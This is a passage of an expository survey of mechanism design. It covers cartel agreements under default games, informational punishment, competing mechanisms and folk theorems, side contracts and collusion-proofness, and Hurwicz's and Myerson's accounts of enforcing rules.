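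The information hurts firm 1 because firm 2 knows that firm 1 has it. If a low-cost firm 2 kept its output at 0.114, firm 1 could use the information to raise its expected profit to 0.015561. But a low-cost firm 2 expects firm 1 to cut back once it learns that firm 2's costs are low, so firm 2 raises its output to 0.133. That increase lowers firm 1's expected profit by slightly more than the information raises it.

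Now suppose a third party offers the firms a cartel agreement. Firm 1 would produce nothing. Firm 2 would produce 0.175, which is the monopoly output for a cost of 0.65, and pay firm 1 0.006944. The firms accept or refuse at the same time, and each then sees the other's answer. In equilibrium:

- A low-cost firm 2 accepts. It earns a monopoly profit of 0.030625 and keeps 0.023681 after the payment. If it refused, firm 1 would take it for a high-cost firm and produce 0.15, which would leave it with 0.01.
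- A high-cost firm 2 refuses. The agreement would make it sell at a loss, while the default game gives it 0.
- Firm 1 accepts. It gets 0.006944 if firm 2 also accepts, and 0.0225 as a monopolist if firm 2 refuses. It would get the same by refusing, because firm 2's answer reveals its cost either way.

Firm 1 therefore ends up with 0.014722 on average.

An agreement that both types of firm 2 accept cannot do the same. Under such an agreement, firm 2 would report its cost after accepting. If it reported a low cost, the cartel terms would apply, and if it reported a high cost, firm 1 would produce 0.15 and firm 2 nothing. But because both types accept, firm 1 learns nothing about firm 2's cost from its acceptance. Firm 1 could refuse and expect 0.014745 from the default game, which is more than the agreement would give it. Any agreement that every type accepts must therefore give firm 1 at least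 0.014745. The usual revelation principle fails because firm 2's report comes too late to affect what firm 1 gets by refusing.

The difference is only about 0.15% of firm 1's profit, so the example proves that such outcomes exist but not that they matter much. Still, a designer who cared more about firm 2's profit than firm 1's would prefer this outcome to any that all types accept. The firm with the lower cost is always the only producer, which maximizes total profit, and firm 1 gets a smaller share of it.

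The designer can reduce firm 1's payoff a little more by revealing less. Suppose a low-cost firm 2 always accepts, while the terms leave a high-cost firm 2 indifferent and it accepts with probability 1/4. Firm 2 then refuses with probability 3/8, which reveals that its cost is high, and accepts with probability 5/8, which raises b to 0.8. If firm 1 refuses, its expected payoff is 3/8 × 0.0225 + 5/8 × 0.01 = 0.014688. Celik and Peters show that no agreement can give firm 1 less than this.

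Other ways of revealing firm 2's cost may not work as well. The firms could talk before the default game, but a firm loses nothing by talking, whereas a firm that refuses an agreement gives up its terms. The firms don't need to see each other's answers. If they learn only whether the agreement took effect, a firm that accepted can infer from its failure that another firm refused.

### When refusals are unnecessary

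The limit of 0.014688 follows from the shape of the graph of firm 1's expected profit against its belief b. Firm 2's answer moves b from its initial value to one of two new values, whose probability-weighted average must equal the initial value. Firm 1's expected profit from refusing is therefore the height, at the initial b, of the straight line joining the points on the graph at the two new values. When b is initially 1/2, the lowest such line runs from b = 0 to b = 0.8. If b starts at 0.8 or more, no such line passes below the graph at the initial b, so nothing firm 2 reveals can lower firm 1's expected profit.

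Celik and Peters generalize this to any number of players with independent types. Their condition must hold for every type of every player, whatever the others believe about her. At the initial beliefs about the others, the default game must give her only one possible payoff, and that payoff must lie on the largest convex function that never exceeds her default-game payoffs as beliefs about the others vary. This means that nothing the others might reveal can lower her payoff on average. If the condition holds, any outcome that an agreement can produce with refusals can also come from an agreement that everyone accepts and answers honestly.

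The proof starts with an equilibrium in which some types refuse, and constructs a new agreement that gives each combination of types the same outcome. If everyone is supposed to accept the new agreement, a player who refuses it learns nothing about the others and plays the default game with her initial beliefs about them. Under the condition, her payoff from refusing is no higher than what she could have been sure of getting by refusing in the original equilibrium. The new agreement gives her at least that much, so she accepts.

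### Threatening to release information

When the condition fails, finding the best agreement means considering every pattern of acceptance and refusal and solving the default game after each one. Balzer and Schneider offer a way around this in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*. The high-cost firm's refusal is useful only because of what it tells firm 1, and something else could convey the same information. Their model has four steps:

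1. The players learn their types and see both the proposed rule and a signaling device. The device turns reports into a public message in a way that everyone knows, possibly with some noise.
2. Each player privately sends a report to the device.
3. The players accept or refuse the rule at the same time.
4. If anyone refuses, everyone learns who did. The device then publishes its message, and they play the default game with their new beliefs. If everyone accepts, they play under the new rule, and the device publishes nothing.

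In the Cournot example, firm 2 would tell the device its cost, and the device would publish it if firm 1 refused. Firm 1 would then expect only 0.014722 from refusing, so both types of firm 2 can accept the agreement that failed before. If the device instead labeled every low-cost firm and a quarter of high-cost firms "low", firm 1's payoff from refusing would fall to 0.014688. Nobody refuses in equilibrium, so the device never publishes anything, and firm 2 neither gains nor loses by lying to it.

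Balzer and Schneider prove that this works for any equilibrium with refusals by constructing a new rule that reproduces its outcomes, including those of the default game. The device sends the message "would have refused" about each type with the probability that this type refused in the original equilibrium. Anyone who refuses the new rule learns exactly what she would have learned by refusing the old one, so she gains nothing by refusing.

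Theorists can therefore assume that everyone accepts and use the revelation principle again. For each player, they first find the disclosure that makes refusing least attractive. They then treat the player's payoff from refusing under that disclosure as fixed and solve an ordinary mechanism design problem. A device can also deter refusal more strongly than actual refusals can, because it can reveal information without giving any type a reason to refuse.

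The device also helps when an informed principal proposes the rule. With a default game, the inscrutability principle can fail, because the principal may want her proposal to reveal something that makes refusing less attractive to the others. If the device publishes this information after a refusal, every type of principal can propose the same rule.

These results require that the possible rules include ones that reproduce whatever the default game would produce, and that the designer can apply one rule to some combinations of reports and another to the rest. Celik and Peters later proposed reciprocal contracts, which can also avoid refusals, but Balzer and Schneider point out that these contracts reveal information even when everyone accepts, which can interfere with incentives for honesty.

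The model also assumes that a player can publicly prove that she refused but can't commit to ignoring the message that follows. Firm 1 might like to promise not to read about its rival's cost, but firm 2 would expect it to read the message anyway. Players must also be able to store information and release it later. Balzer and Schneider suggest that people in a legal dispute could tell their attorneys to release certain facts if settlement talks fail, and that firms negotiating an industry standard could release test versions of their products. Dequiedt (2006) had already studied contracts that every party can veto, and according to Celik and Peters, a rejected mechanism in that model can still send messages about the players who accepted it.

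The threat to release information after a refusal works only if whoever holds the information would release it. If the holder can say anything after a refusal, the results no longer hold. The threat can still be credible if she chooses what to disclose after the refusal but has to show how she reached her message. In the Cournot example, proving its cost would raise a low-cost firm 2's profit from 0.013061 to 0.017778, while a high-cost firm 2 earns nothing either way.

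Balzer and Schneider also give an example in which the threat of disclosure fails. An incumbent firm knows which of two technologies customers want, and an entrant must choose which to build. The more similar their products are, the fiercer the competition, so the incumbent wants the entrant to guess wrong. If the entrant learned the truth, it would build a similar product and earn nothing, so the threat could make it accept an agreement. But once the entrant has refused, the incumbent would rather stay silent. The entrant can't deter this by drawing a conclusion from silence, because if it inferred that customers want one technology, an incumbent who knew they want the other would gain by staying silent.

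### Agreements that break down on purpose

Players' beliefs after a refusal are hard to specify because nobody expects one. If an agreement sometimes fails even when everyone has accepted it, reaching the default game is no longer a surprise, and Bayes' rule determines what the players believe there.

*Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) provides some of the underlying theory, though it covers communication before a game, not vetoes. It compares mediators who always follow their instructions with mediators who occasionally make small random errors. If the mediator can make errors, a player who gets an unexpected message can attribute it to the mediator rather than to another player's departure from the equilibrium. Small errors by the players themselves can support the same outcomes when there are three or more players, but may support fewer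 when there are only two.

A mediator can also make such breakdowns look like refusals. In *Trembling mechanisms*, Correia-da-Silva gives an example in which firm P, with a unit cost of 0, offers a cartel agreement to firm A, whose cost is either 0 or 1/3. If firm A refuses, they compete by choosing outputs. Let m be the probability that firm P then assigns to the high cost. A low-cost firm A earns ((36 − m)/90)² and a high-cost one earns ((21 − m)/90)². Both profits fall as m rises, so firm P would like to treat anyone who refuses as a high-cost firm. Refusing would then earn the low-cost type 0.151 and the high-cost type 0.049, and firm P could offer them exactly these amounts.

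This belief would fail a test like Cramton and Palfrey's. If firm P kept its original belief after a refusal, both types of firm A would do strictly better by refusing, so the two types together are a credible veto set.

In Correia-da-Silva's solution, firm A chooses its contract through a mediator. When firm A chooses the contract meant for a high-cost firm, the mediator occasionally tells firm P that firm A has refused. In equilibrium, every refusal that firm P hears about therefore comes from a high-cost firm. If a low-cost firm A actually refuses, firm P can't distinguish this from a false report and treats firm A as high-cost. This reverses Cramton and Palfrey's conclusion about cartels, but it creates a small chance that a worthwhile agreement will fail.

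With three firms, a mediator can also influence what players believe about a firm that didn't refuse. Normally, if firm A refuses unexpectedly, the other players learn nothing about firm B's cost, which is independent of A's. But if the mediator imitates a refusal by firm A mainly when both A and B have reported high costs, firm P will infer from a refusal by A that B's cost is probably high too. Firm P then expects weaker competition and produces more. In Correia-da-Silva's example, this reduces the profit a low-cost firm A would get by refusing, from 0.111 to about 0.110.

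Private messages have a larger effect, reducing this profit to about 0.098. In Celik and Peters's example, suppose the mediator occasionally imitates a refusal by firm 1 and then tells firm 1 its rival's cost. A low-cost firm 2 knows this and produces 0.133. If firm 1 really refuses, the mediator tells it nothing, but firm 2 can't tell the difference and still produces 0.133. Firm 1 then faces the higher output without knowing its rival's cost. Its best output is 0.117, for an expected profit of 0.0136, compared with 0.0147 when the device publishes its message.

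There are limits to what a mediator can get the other players to do. According to *Self-rejecting mechanisms* (2020), the published version of Correia-da-Silva's paper, a punishment is credible if the mediator asks each type of player to take only actions that this type would take in some equilibrium of the default game with an informed mediator.

These methods fail if a player can prove that her refusal was genuine, and Correia-da-Silva notes that she would always want to. Balzer and Schneider assume that she can, for example by publicly walking out of peace talks. Imitated refusals are therefore better suited to confidential negotiations through a trusted go-between, while informational punishment is better suited to negotiations in which everyone can see who walked out.

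## What happens when several parties write rules at the same time?

So far, the players have considered one proposed rule at a time. But rival auction houses each set their own terms, donors promise to match one another's gifts, and bidders sometimes sign a private agreement to get around the auctioneer's rules. Each party's best rules then depend on everyone else's, and the rules may refer to one another.

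### When participants know what the rivals offer

In a game of *competing mechanisms*, several designers each post a mechanism, and participants see all of them before sending messages to the designers. Unlike the informed principal, these designers usually have no private information. The participants know their own types and what each designer's rivals are offering.

As a result, a designer may need to ask participants about more than their types. Peck (1997), in *A Note on Competing Mechanisms and the Revelation Principle*, shows this with two firms that have one unit each and three consumers, one each of types a, b and c. Each consumer can visit only one firm. Firm 1's unit is worth nothing to a, $1.50 to b and, let us say, $4 to c. Firm 1 asks its visitors for their types and applies these rules:

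- A visitor who comes alone pays $2 for the unit.
- If two visitors report the same type, nobody buys.
- Otherwise, a visitor who reports c buys for $2. If the only reports are a and b, the one who reports b buys for $1.

Firm 2 chooses its terms at random, and two of the possibilities matter here. In one, it gives away a product that only b wants, so b goes to firm 2, and a and c visit firm 1. Since c knows that b is elsewhere, she claims to be b and pays $1. In the other, firm 2 destroys its unit, and a and b each visit firm 1 half of the time. Consumer c now gains $2 by telling the truth and only $1.25 on average by claiming to be b, because the real b may turn up, so she tells the truth and pays $2.

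Firm 1 can therefore face the same two visitors, a and c, and charge $1 in one case and $2 in the other. If the visitors honestly reported only their types, their reports would be the same in both cases, and so would the price. To reproduce the original outcome with honest reports, firm 1 would also have to ask them what firm 2 is offering.

Peck's example works only because firm 2 chooses at random. If each firm's choice is predictable, rules under which participants report only their types can reproduce what happens in equilibrium. Even then, a designer may want to ask about rivals' offers in order to deter offers that nobody makes in equilibrium.

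In *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents*, Yamashita describes two retailers who want to sell a product made of two components. A different manufacturer makes each component at a cost of 1, and the product sells for 10. Each manufacturer can work with only one retailer and knows part of what customers want. If the retailers ask only about demand, neither can buy the components at cost, because the other would offer the manufacturers slightly more.

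Suppose retailer 1 also asks each manufacturer whether retailer 2 is behaving normally or "deviating". If both answer "deviating", she pays them 10 each and orders nothing. Otherwise, she pays 1 for each component. If retailer 2 tried to lure the manufacturers away, they could both answer "deviating" and collect 20 in total from retailer 1. Retailer 2 can't match that with a product that sells for 10, so he makes no offer, and retailer 1 earns 8, as she would without a rival.

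### Mechanisms that refer to one another

If firm 1 can ask participants about firm 2's mechanism, firm 2 can ask them about firm 1's, including what firm 1 asks about firm 2. Peck explains that this makes it hard to say which mechanisms are possible, because listing them requires knowing what participants might report, which itself depends on the mechanisms. For example, if two shops each promise to charge slightly less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

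In 1999, Larry Epstein and Michael Peters dealt with this regress by constructing a *universal set of mechanisms*. As Yamashita describes it, a participant's message consists of their type and a sequence of expected payoffs that reflects what the rival designer is offering. Any equilibrium outcome of a game of competing mechanisms, whatever mechanisms the game allows, is also an equilibrium outcome when designers choose from the universal set. But the messages are quite complex, as *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (2021) notes.

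In Yamashita's solution, participants tell each designer what to do instead of describing what her rivals have done. In a *recommendation mechanism*, each participant reports a type and recommends a direct mechanism, meaning a rule that turns reported types into a decision. The designer adopts a recommendation if all participants, or all but one, agree on it. Otherwise, she takes some fixed decision.

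To see how much this allows, suppose two shopkeepers sell the same good to three shoppers, who each value it at 10. The good costs the shopkeepers nothing. If they could only post prices, they would undercut each other until the price was 0. Now suppose each promises to charge whatever price at least two of the three shoppers recommend. A price of 10 can then be an equilibrium:

1. All three shoppers recommend 10 to both shopkeepers, who earn 15 each on average.
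2. No shopper can lower the price alone, because the other two recommendations still agree.
3. If one shopkeeper posted a price of 9 instead and her rival still charged 10, she would sell to everyone and earn 27.
4. But the shoppers see her new offer and all recommend a price of 0 to her rival. She sells nothing, so she has no reason to make the offer.

The same argument supports any price between 0 and 10. Game theorists call a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium a *folk theorem*. Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, proves one for competing designers. With at least three participants, an outcome can occur in an equilibrium without randomization exactly when it is incentive compatible and gives each designer at least a certain threshold payoff. A designer's threshold is the payoff she gets when her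 rivals choose the mechanisms that hurt her most, she responds as well as she can, and the participants then play whichever equilibrium is worst for her. In the shop example, both thresholds are 0.

These equilibria require odd behavior. All three shoppers recommend a price of 10, although each would prefer 0, because no single recommendation changes the outcome. The durability test had a similar problem with votes. If just two shoppers agreed to recommend 0, both shopkeepers would have to give the good away. Similarly, the two manufacturers could both answer "deviating" when retailer 2 has done nothing, and collect 10 each. The threats work only if participants coordinate to punish a designer but never coordinate for their own benefit.

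### When participants can't or won't punish

The shoppers can also punish a shopkeeper only if they can talk to her rival. In many markets, people communicate only with the seller or employer they choose to deal with. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021), in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, give an example in which this restriction eliminates every outcome that the folk theorem seems to promise, except the worst. Two designers each choose A, B or C, with these payoffs for designer 1 and designer 2:

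| | Designer 2 chooses A | Designer 2 chooses B | Designer 2 chooses C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Designer 1 chooses B | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Designer 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Either designer can guarantee a payoff of 0 by choosing C, and can hold the other to 0 in the same way, so both thresholds are 0. If both chose A, each would get 1, but designer 2 would gain by switching to B. Designer 1 can deter this only by switching away from A in response. One participant always deals with designer 1, and the other two always deal with designer 2. Designer 1 can therefore learn about the switch only from her own participant, who prefers her to choose A when designer 2 chooses B. He sends whatever message leads her to choose A, so she cannot deter the switch. In every equilibrium, both designers get 0.

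In another example from the same paper, communication can lower a designer's payoff further than a threshold based on simple mechanisms would suggest. Two participants each decide which of two designers to join, and designer 2 suffers a large loss if both join her or neither does. If the designers' decisions can depend only on who joins them, designer 2 gets 10 in every equilibrium in which the designers don't choose their mechanisms at random. If one participant can send one extra message to designer 1, designer 2 can get anything from 0 to 10. This is because designer 1 can now set terms under which the participants choose at random whom to join if designer 2 deviates, so she risks attracting both or neither.

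A designer may also be able to protect herself by giving participants different information. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, call this *private disclosure*. In their example, two designers each choose A or B, and the right choice for designer 1 depends on a state that is also A or B with equal probability. Designer 1 wants to hurt designer 2, who gets 5 if designer 1's choice matches the state and 6 if it doesn't. Participants 1 and 2 know the state, and participant 3 does not. All three participants get the same payoff:

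| Designer 1's choice | Designer 2's choice | Each participant's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the state | Matches the state | 8 |
| Matches the state | Doesn't match | 1 |
| Doesn't match | Either | 4.5 |

Without private disclosures, designer 1 can use the two informed participants to check each other's reports, so she can always match the state and hold designer 2's payoff to 5. Now suppose designer 2 chooses A with probability 0.6 and tells only participant 1 her choice. If designer 2's choice doesn't match the state, participant 1 wants designer 1's choice not to match either, since that gives him 4.5 instead of 1. Designer 1 therefore can't let his reports affect her choice. Participant 3 doesn't know the state, so designer 1 can rely only on participant 2's reports. Participant 2 expects 5.2 if she matches state A, but only 3.8 if she matches state B, compared with 4.5 if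 she doesn't match. He therefore prefers that she choose A in both states. Designer 1 chooses A in both states, and designer 2 gets 6 half of the time.

Designer 2 can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 5⅙ in any equilibrium by choosing the probability carefully, whatever mechanism her rival uses. Some of the equilibria in Yamashita's folk theorem therefore disappear once designers can talk to participants privately. Attar and colleagues suggest that an auctioneer might gain in a similar way by telling only some bidders the reserve price.

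Private disclosures can also create new equilibria. In a second example, designer 2 sends each of two participants a signal that is either 1 or 2. She takes one decision if the signals match and another if they don't. Neither participant can infer anything about the decision from his own signal, but designer 1 collects both signals and learns the decision. This lets the designers coordinate without telling the participants enough to make them lie. One type of participant would get 3 from honesty and 5 from lying if he knew that the signals matched. Because he doesn't know, he expects 4.5 either way and is willing to be honest. Each designer gets 10, the maximum. Attar and colleagues prove that no equilibrium without private disclosures achieves this, even if the designers can use Epstein and Peters's universal set.

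The paper also provides a replacement for the revelation principle. Each designer can ask participants for their types and the private signals they have received from rival designers. One round of signals followed by one round of reports is enough, since further rounds don't add equilibrium outcomes.

### Players who promise to pay one another

Players can also change a game by promising to pay one another for certain actions, without designing a whole mechanism. By the logic of the Coase theorem, this should lead to efficient outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test the idea in a model with no private information. In the first stage, all players simultaneously announce binding promises, which can depend on anyone's actions. In the second stage, they play the game with their payoffs adjusted for the promised payments.

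In one example, two people each decide whether to contribute a unit of a public good at a cost of 5. Each of them gets a benefit of 4 from the first unit and 3 from the second. Without promises, neither contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute. But player 1 can do better by promising instead to pay player 2 slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for each contribution that either of them makes:

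| Who contributes | No promises | Each promises 2 for the other's contribution | Player 1 switches to 1.1 for every contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, player 1 does better by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this and contributes alone to collect 1.1. Player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while the total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Player 1 has also promised to pay player 2 if she herself contributes. This promise cancels more than half of the reward player 2 offered her and so commits her to not contributing.

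Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most she could secure if she alone could make promises. Here it is 3 for each player. With two players, an outcome can occur in an equilibrium without randomization only if both get at least their solo payoffs. Otherwise, a player getting less could cancel the other's promises by promising to return everything she had been promised, then add the promises she would have made alone. The solo payoffs add up to 6, but the players can get at most 4 together, so no outcome meets this condition. The only equilibria involve random promises and are inefficient.

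Promises can even eliminate an efficient equilibrium. In another example, each player has three actions, and only three combinations give anyone a positive payoff. One gives both players 2 and is an equilibrium. Another gives 3 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, and the third does the reverse. Player 1 can promise to pay player 2 for choosing the action that makes her payoff of 3 possible. The payment is tiny if player 1 chooses the matching action and large if she doesn't. Player 2 then always chooses that action, and player 1 matches it and pays almost nothing. Since player 2 can make the same kind of promise, both have solo payoffs of 3, and the efficient equilibrium, which gives them only 2 each, doesn't survive. By contrast, if two players want to coordinate and can get either 2 each or 1 each, only the better equilibrium survives.

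With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie's results are closer to what Coase's argument predicts. Suppose player A promises to pay B 100 if A fails to contribute. With only two players, B can cancel the commitment by promising to give the money back. If A also promises 100 to C, B would have to return her own 100 and pay A another 100 to cover what A owes C. Larger groups can therefore make commitments that no single member can cheaply undo. But they can also use this method to commit to not contributing, so it does not guarantee efficiency. It also relies on players being able to promise more money than they may have.

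The result for two players depends on which promises they can make and when. In earlier models, matching schemes led to efficient contributions, but players could pay only in proportion to what others contributed, which rules out player 1's promise to pay for her own contribution. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that certain more efficient equilibria survive if two players take turns making offers. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that where free contracting fails, we should expect institutions to emerge that restrict side contracts or have third parties enforce mutual agreements. In the public good example, both players could gain from a rule that limits what they may promise.

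### Contracts that depend on other contracts

Player 2's promise depends on what player 1 does, not on what player 1 promises, so player 1 can exploit it. Suppose each player could instead sign a contract that reads, "I will contribute if you sign this same contract." If either player signed anything else, both would be free to do as they liked, and neither would contribute. If both sign, each gets a payoff of 2, and a player who refused would get 0, so the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. The outcome in which nobody contributes is also an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by signing alone.

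The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 with computer programs that can read one another before choosing an action. If contracts can also commit players to punish anyone who refuses to sign, another folk theorem holds. Ehud Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that two players who know each other's payoffs can reach any combination of actions, including random ones, that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on them.

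Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, drop the assumption that contracts can enforce punishments, and allow for private information. In their model, each player submits a *reciprocal contract*, which contains an announcement about the player's own type, which can be vague, and a list of the rules that would follow from each combination of announcements. If all the players submit the same list, those rules take effect. If any list differs, all the contracts are void and the players return to the default game, having heard one another's announcements.

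In the previous section, a firm could lower its rival's payoff from the default game by refusing a cartel agreement, which revealed its cost. With reciprocal contracts, it can reveal the same information while agreeing. Celik and Peters show this in a version of the same Cournot example in which firm 1's cost is also private.

A low-cost firm 2 always announces "probably low", while a high-cost firm 2 announces "probably low" a quarter of the time and "high" otherwise. This lowers what firm 1 can expect from refusing, just as firm 2's refusals did before, so the cartel can offer firm 1 slightly less. Nobody has to refuse in equilibrium. However, firm 2 must be willing to follow this pattern. A high-cost firm 2 sometimes makes each announcement, so the cartel's terms must leave it indifferent between the two.

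### Participants who make side agreements

People who are subject to an official mechanism can also write their own rules to get around it, as the two shoppers would if they agreed to recommend a price of 0. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort introduced an influential model of this problem in 1997. After the designer announces the official mechanism, a third party proposes a side contract that coordinates the participants' reports and arranges payments between them. The participants don't know one another's types, so the side contract must give them reasons to join and to be honest about their own types. If anyone refuses it, they all play the official mechanism independently.

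A mechanism is *collusion-proof* if the third party can't do better than letting everyone report honestly. Laffont and Martimort showed that a designer in their setting loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof mechanisms. The reasoning resembles the revelation principle. If participants would use a side contract, the designer can build its effects into the official rules.

Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that in many settings, collusion does not reduce the designer's payoff. Suppose a buyer needs one unit from either of two firms, whose costs are independently 0 or 10 with equal probability. The buyer asks both firms for their costs, buys from the one that reports the lower cost, and pays it the cost that the other reported. A coin toss settles ties. If both firms are honest, the buyer pays 0 when both costs are 0 and 10 otherwise, which averages 7.5. But two firms with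 costs of 0 could agree to report 10 and split the money, so the buyer would always pay 10.

The buyer can prevent this by fixing the total payment at 7.5 and letting the reports determine only how the firms divide it and who supplies the unit:

| Reported costs | Original payments | Payments with a fixed total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 | 0 to each | 3.75 to each |
| One 0, one 10 | 10 to the low-cost firm, 0 to the other | 6.25 to the low-cost firm, 1.25 to the other |
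| Both 10 | 10 to the chosen firm, 0 to the other | 3.75 to each |

Under either scheme, an honest firm expects a profit of 5 if its cost is 0 and no profit if its cost is 10, and it can't gain by lying on its own. Under the new scheme, the firms can't gain by lying together either. No set of reports raises the total payment, so the firms could gain together only by lowering the cost of production, and the scheme already chooses a low-cost firm whenever there is one.

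The scheme works only if the firms commit to it before they can collude. If both firms have costs of 10, they receive a total of only 7.5 for supplying the unit, so they would both stay out if they could compare costs before committing. The firm that supplies the unit in this case loses 6.25, so the firms must also be able to bear such a loss and care only about their average profit.

How participants negotiate their side agreement can also matter. Celik and Peters find that when participants collude through reciprocal contracts, a designer can achieve some outcomes that earlier researchers considered vulnerable to collusion. The difference disappears in a commonly studied case with private values and payments between players.

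### What can theory predict if almost anything can be an equilibrium?

The folk theorem allows any price from 0 to 10, so we can't use it to predict what the three shoppers will pay. A model in which shopkeepers can only post prices gives a single answer, but only because of that restriction. In the example with one extra message, a prediction of exactly 10 became a range from 0 to 10. A precise prediction from a model with simple mechanisms is therefore only as good as the reasons to think that designers will keep to them. Attar and colleagues raise this concern about much of the applied research on competing sellers, which usually assumes that sellers ask buyers only about their types.

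Even the folk theorem rules out some outcomes. If the shoppers had independent private valuations, no equilibrium could make each of them pay their full valuation, because they would understate it.

The theory is also better at explaining when rivals can sustain high prices than at predicting which price they will choose. In the shop example, the shopkeepers can sustain a high price only if shoppers notice a new offer, can tell the other shopkeeper about it, and don't band together to demand a lower price. An economist can look for these conditions in a real market, and a regulator may be able to change them.

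The shopkeepers must also keep their promises. A shopkeeper who has promised to follow the shoppers' recommendations has to give the good away when they tell her to, and retailer 1 has to pay 20 and receive nothing if both manufacturers say that her rival has deviated. If nobody could enforce these promises, the threats would not be credible, and rivals could ignore them.

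## Who enforces the chosen rules, and can rule makers bind themselves?

The shopkeepers could keep their prices high only because someone would enforce their promises. Most models of rule choice leave out this enforcer. Hurwicz discussed the problem of enforcement in his Nobel lecture. Its title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because the guards couldn't be trusted either.

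### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz distinguishes between the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, and the true game, which contains every move the players could make, legal or not, and what would actually result.

In the earlier example of three firms and a subsidy of 7, the legal game lets each firm either abate and claim the subsidy or do neither. All three abate, and this is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the true game, a firm can also claim the subsidy without abating, and the firm with a cost of 7 gains 4 by doing so.

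Hurwicz argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself, although some people say it does. In equilibrium, nobody gains by a legal departure, but a player might still gain by breaking the rules. There must also be machinery to turn choices into outcomes. Even if all three firms were honest, somebody would have to collect the levies, check who had abated and pay the subsidies. Hurwicz calls this wider task "implementation", and it requires money, information and legal authority as well as penalties.

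Under a strict standard, rules are enforceable only if every illegal strategy is worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this might be too demanding, because people who normally obey the law may stop when everyone else is breaking it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, proposes a weaker standard, under which rules are enforceable if each player's best choice is legal whenever they expect everyone else to act legally. A law requiring people to drive on the right meets the weaker standard but not the strict one, because a driver surrounded by people driving on the left does better to join them.

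The subsidy scheme fails even the weaker standard, because the cost-7 firm gains by cheating when it expects the other two to be honest.

### Who guards the guardians?

A fine of 6, imposed with certainty, would stop the cost-7 firm from cheating. But the firm could offer the inspector 3 to overlook its false claim and still gain 1. A second inspector could watch the first but might also take bribes, and so might every inspector added after that.

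Hurwicz thought everyday experience was less gloomy than this regress suggests, and he described several ways it can stop. Some penalties need no guardian, such as spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. Some people, such as an honest judge, may also have both the power and the wish to see the rules kept. Hurwicz calls them *intervenors*.

Enforcement can also work without anyone so public-spirited. If the inspectors' supervisors hold elected office, voters can remove those who tolerate bribery. Ambition may also lead officials to act against bribery. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. The officials did not face election, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

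Finally, the guardians can form a circle. With three, for example, guard 1 protects a treasure and also checks on guard 3, who checks on guard 2, who checks on guard 1. The circle needs no fourth guard, but Hurwicz assumes that watching someone is enough to keep them honest. If the three could divide the treasure among themselves, each would have a reason to ignore the theft.

Myerson also points out that guard 1 cannot judge whether guard 3 has done his job without knowing a good deal about what guard 2 has been doing. The members of the circle therefore have to judge one another collectively, as in a court where all of them hear the evidence.

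Enforcers also need something to lose. Gary Becker and George Stigler showed in 1974 that to keep an official honest, the rewards he would lose if caught must be worth at least the gain from abusing his post divided by the chance of getting caught. If an inspector can take a bribe of 3 and has a 1/4 chance of being caught, those rewards must be worth at least 12. An employer could recover this cost by charging new inspectors 12 for the job. But whoever sells the jobs could then gain by convicting honest inspectors and selling their jobs again.

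Myerson uses a model of a ruler and a provincial governor to study this temptation. The ruler can't see whether the governor is corrupt, but does see crises in her province. Suppose corruption is worth 2 a year to the governor and raises the expected number of crises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. To deter it, the ruler must cut her expected future rewards by 2/0.4 = 5 after each crisis. Suppose also that she could get 10 by rebelling. While she is in office, her expected future rewards must always be at least 15, because otherwise the next crisis would leave her with less than 10 and she would rebel.

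If a crisis occurs when the ruler owes an official 17, he can't just reduce this to 12. Instead, he calls her to court for a trial. With probability 0.8 he reinstates her with rewards worth 15, and otherwise he dismisses her with nothing, so the trial is worth 12 to her on average. But once she is at court, she can't rebel, and he would always rather dismiss her and sell the post to someone else. The trial therefore needs witnesses who can hurt the ruler if he cheats. In Myerson's account, the ruler's other high officials can do this, because they would turn corrupt or rebel if they stopped trusting his promises to them.

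The regress ends here with a small group whose members all benefit from trusting one another. If they let one member be unjustly convicted, they risk losing that trust, and with it their hold on power against rival groups. This explains how rules can survive without a higher authority, but the rules may not be good for anyone outside the group. It also implies that a constitution needs privileged people to defend it. Myerson therefore considers the identity of the first officeholders, such as the American Founding Fathers, as essential to a constitution as its text.

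### Are institutions rules or equilibria?

Hurwicz identifies an institution with its rules, or game form, and treats enforcement as a separate matter. In a 1981 book that Hurwicz cites, the economist Andrew Schotter instead counts something as a social institution only if its members or an outside authority police it. Hurwicz gives Prohibition as an example of a law that was never effectively enforced. In his view it was a set of rules that failed, but by Schotter's definition an unpoliced ban is not an institution.

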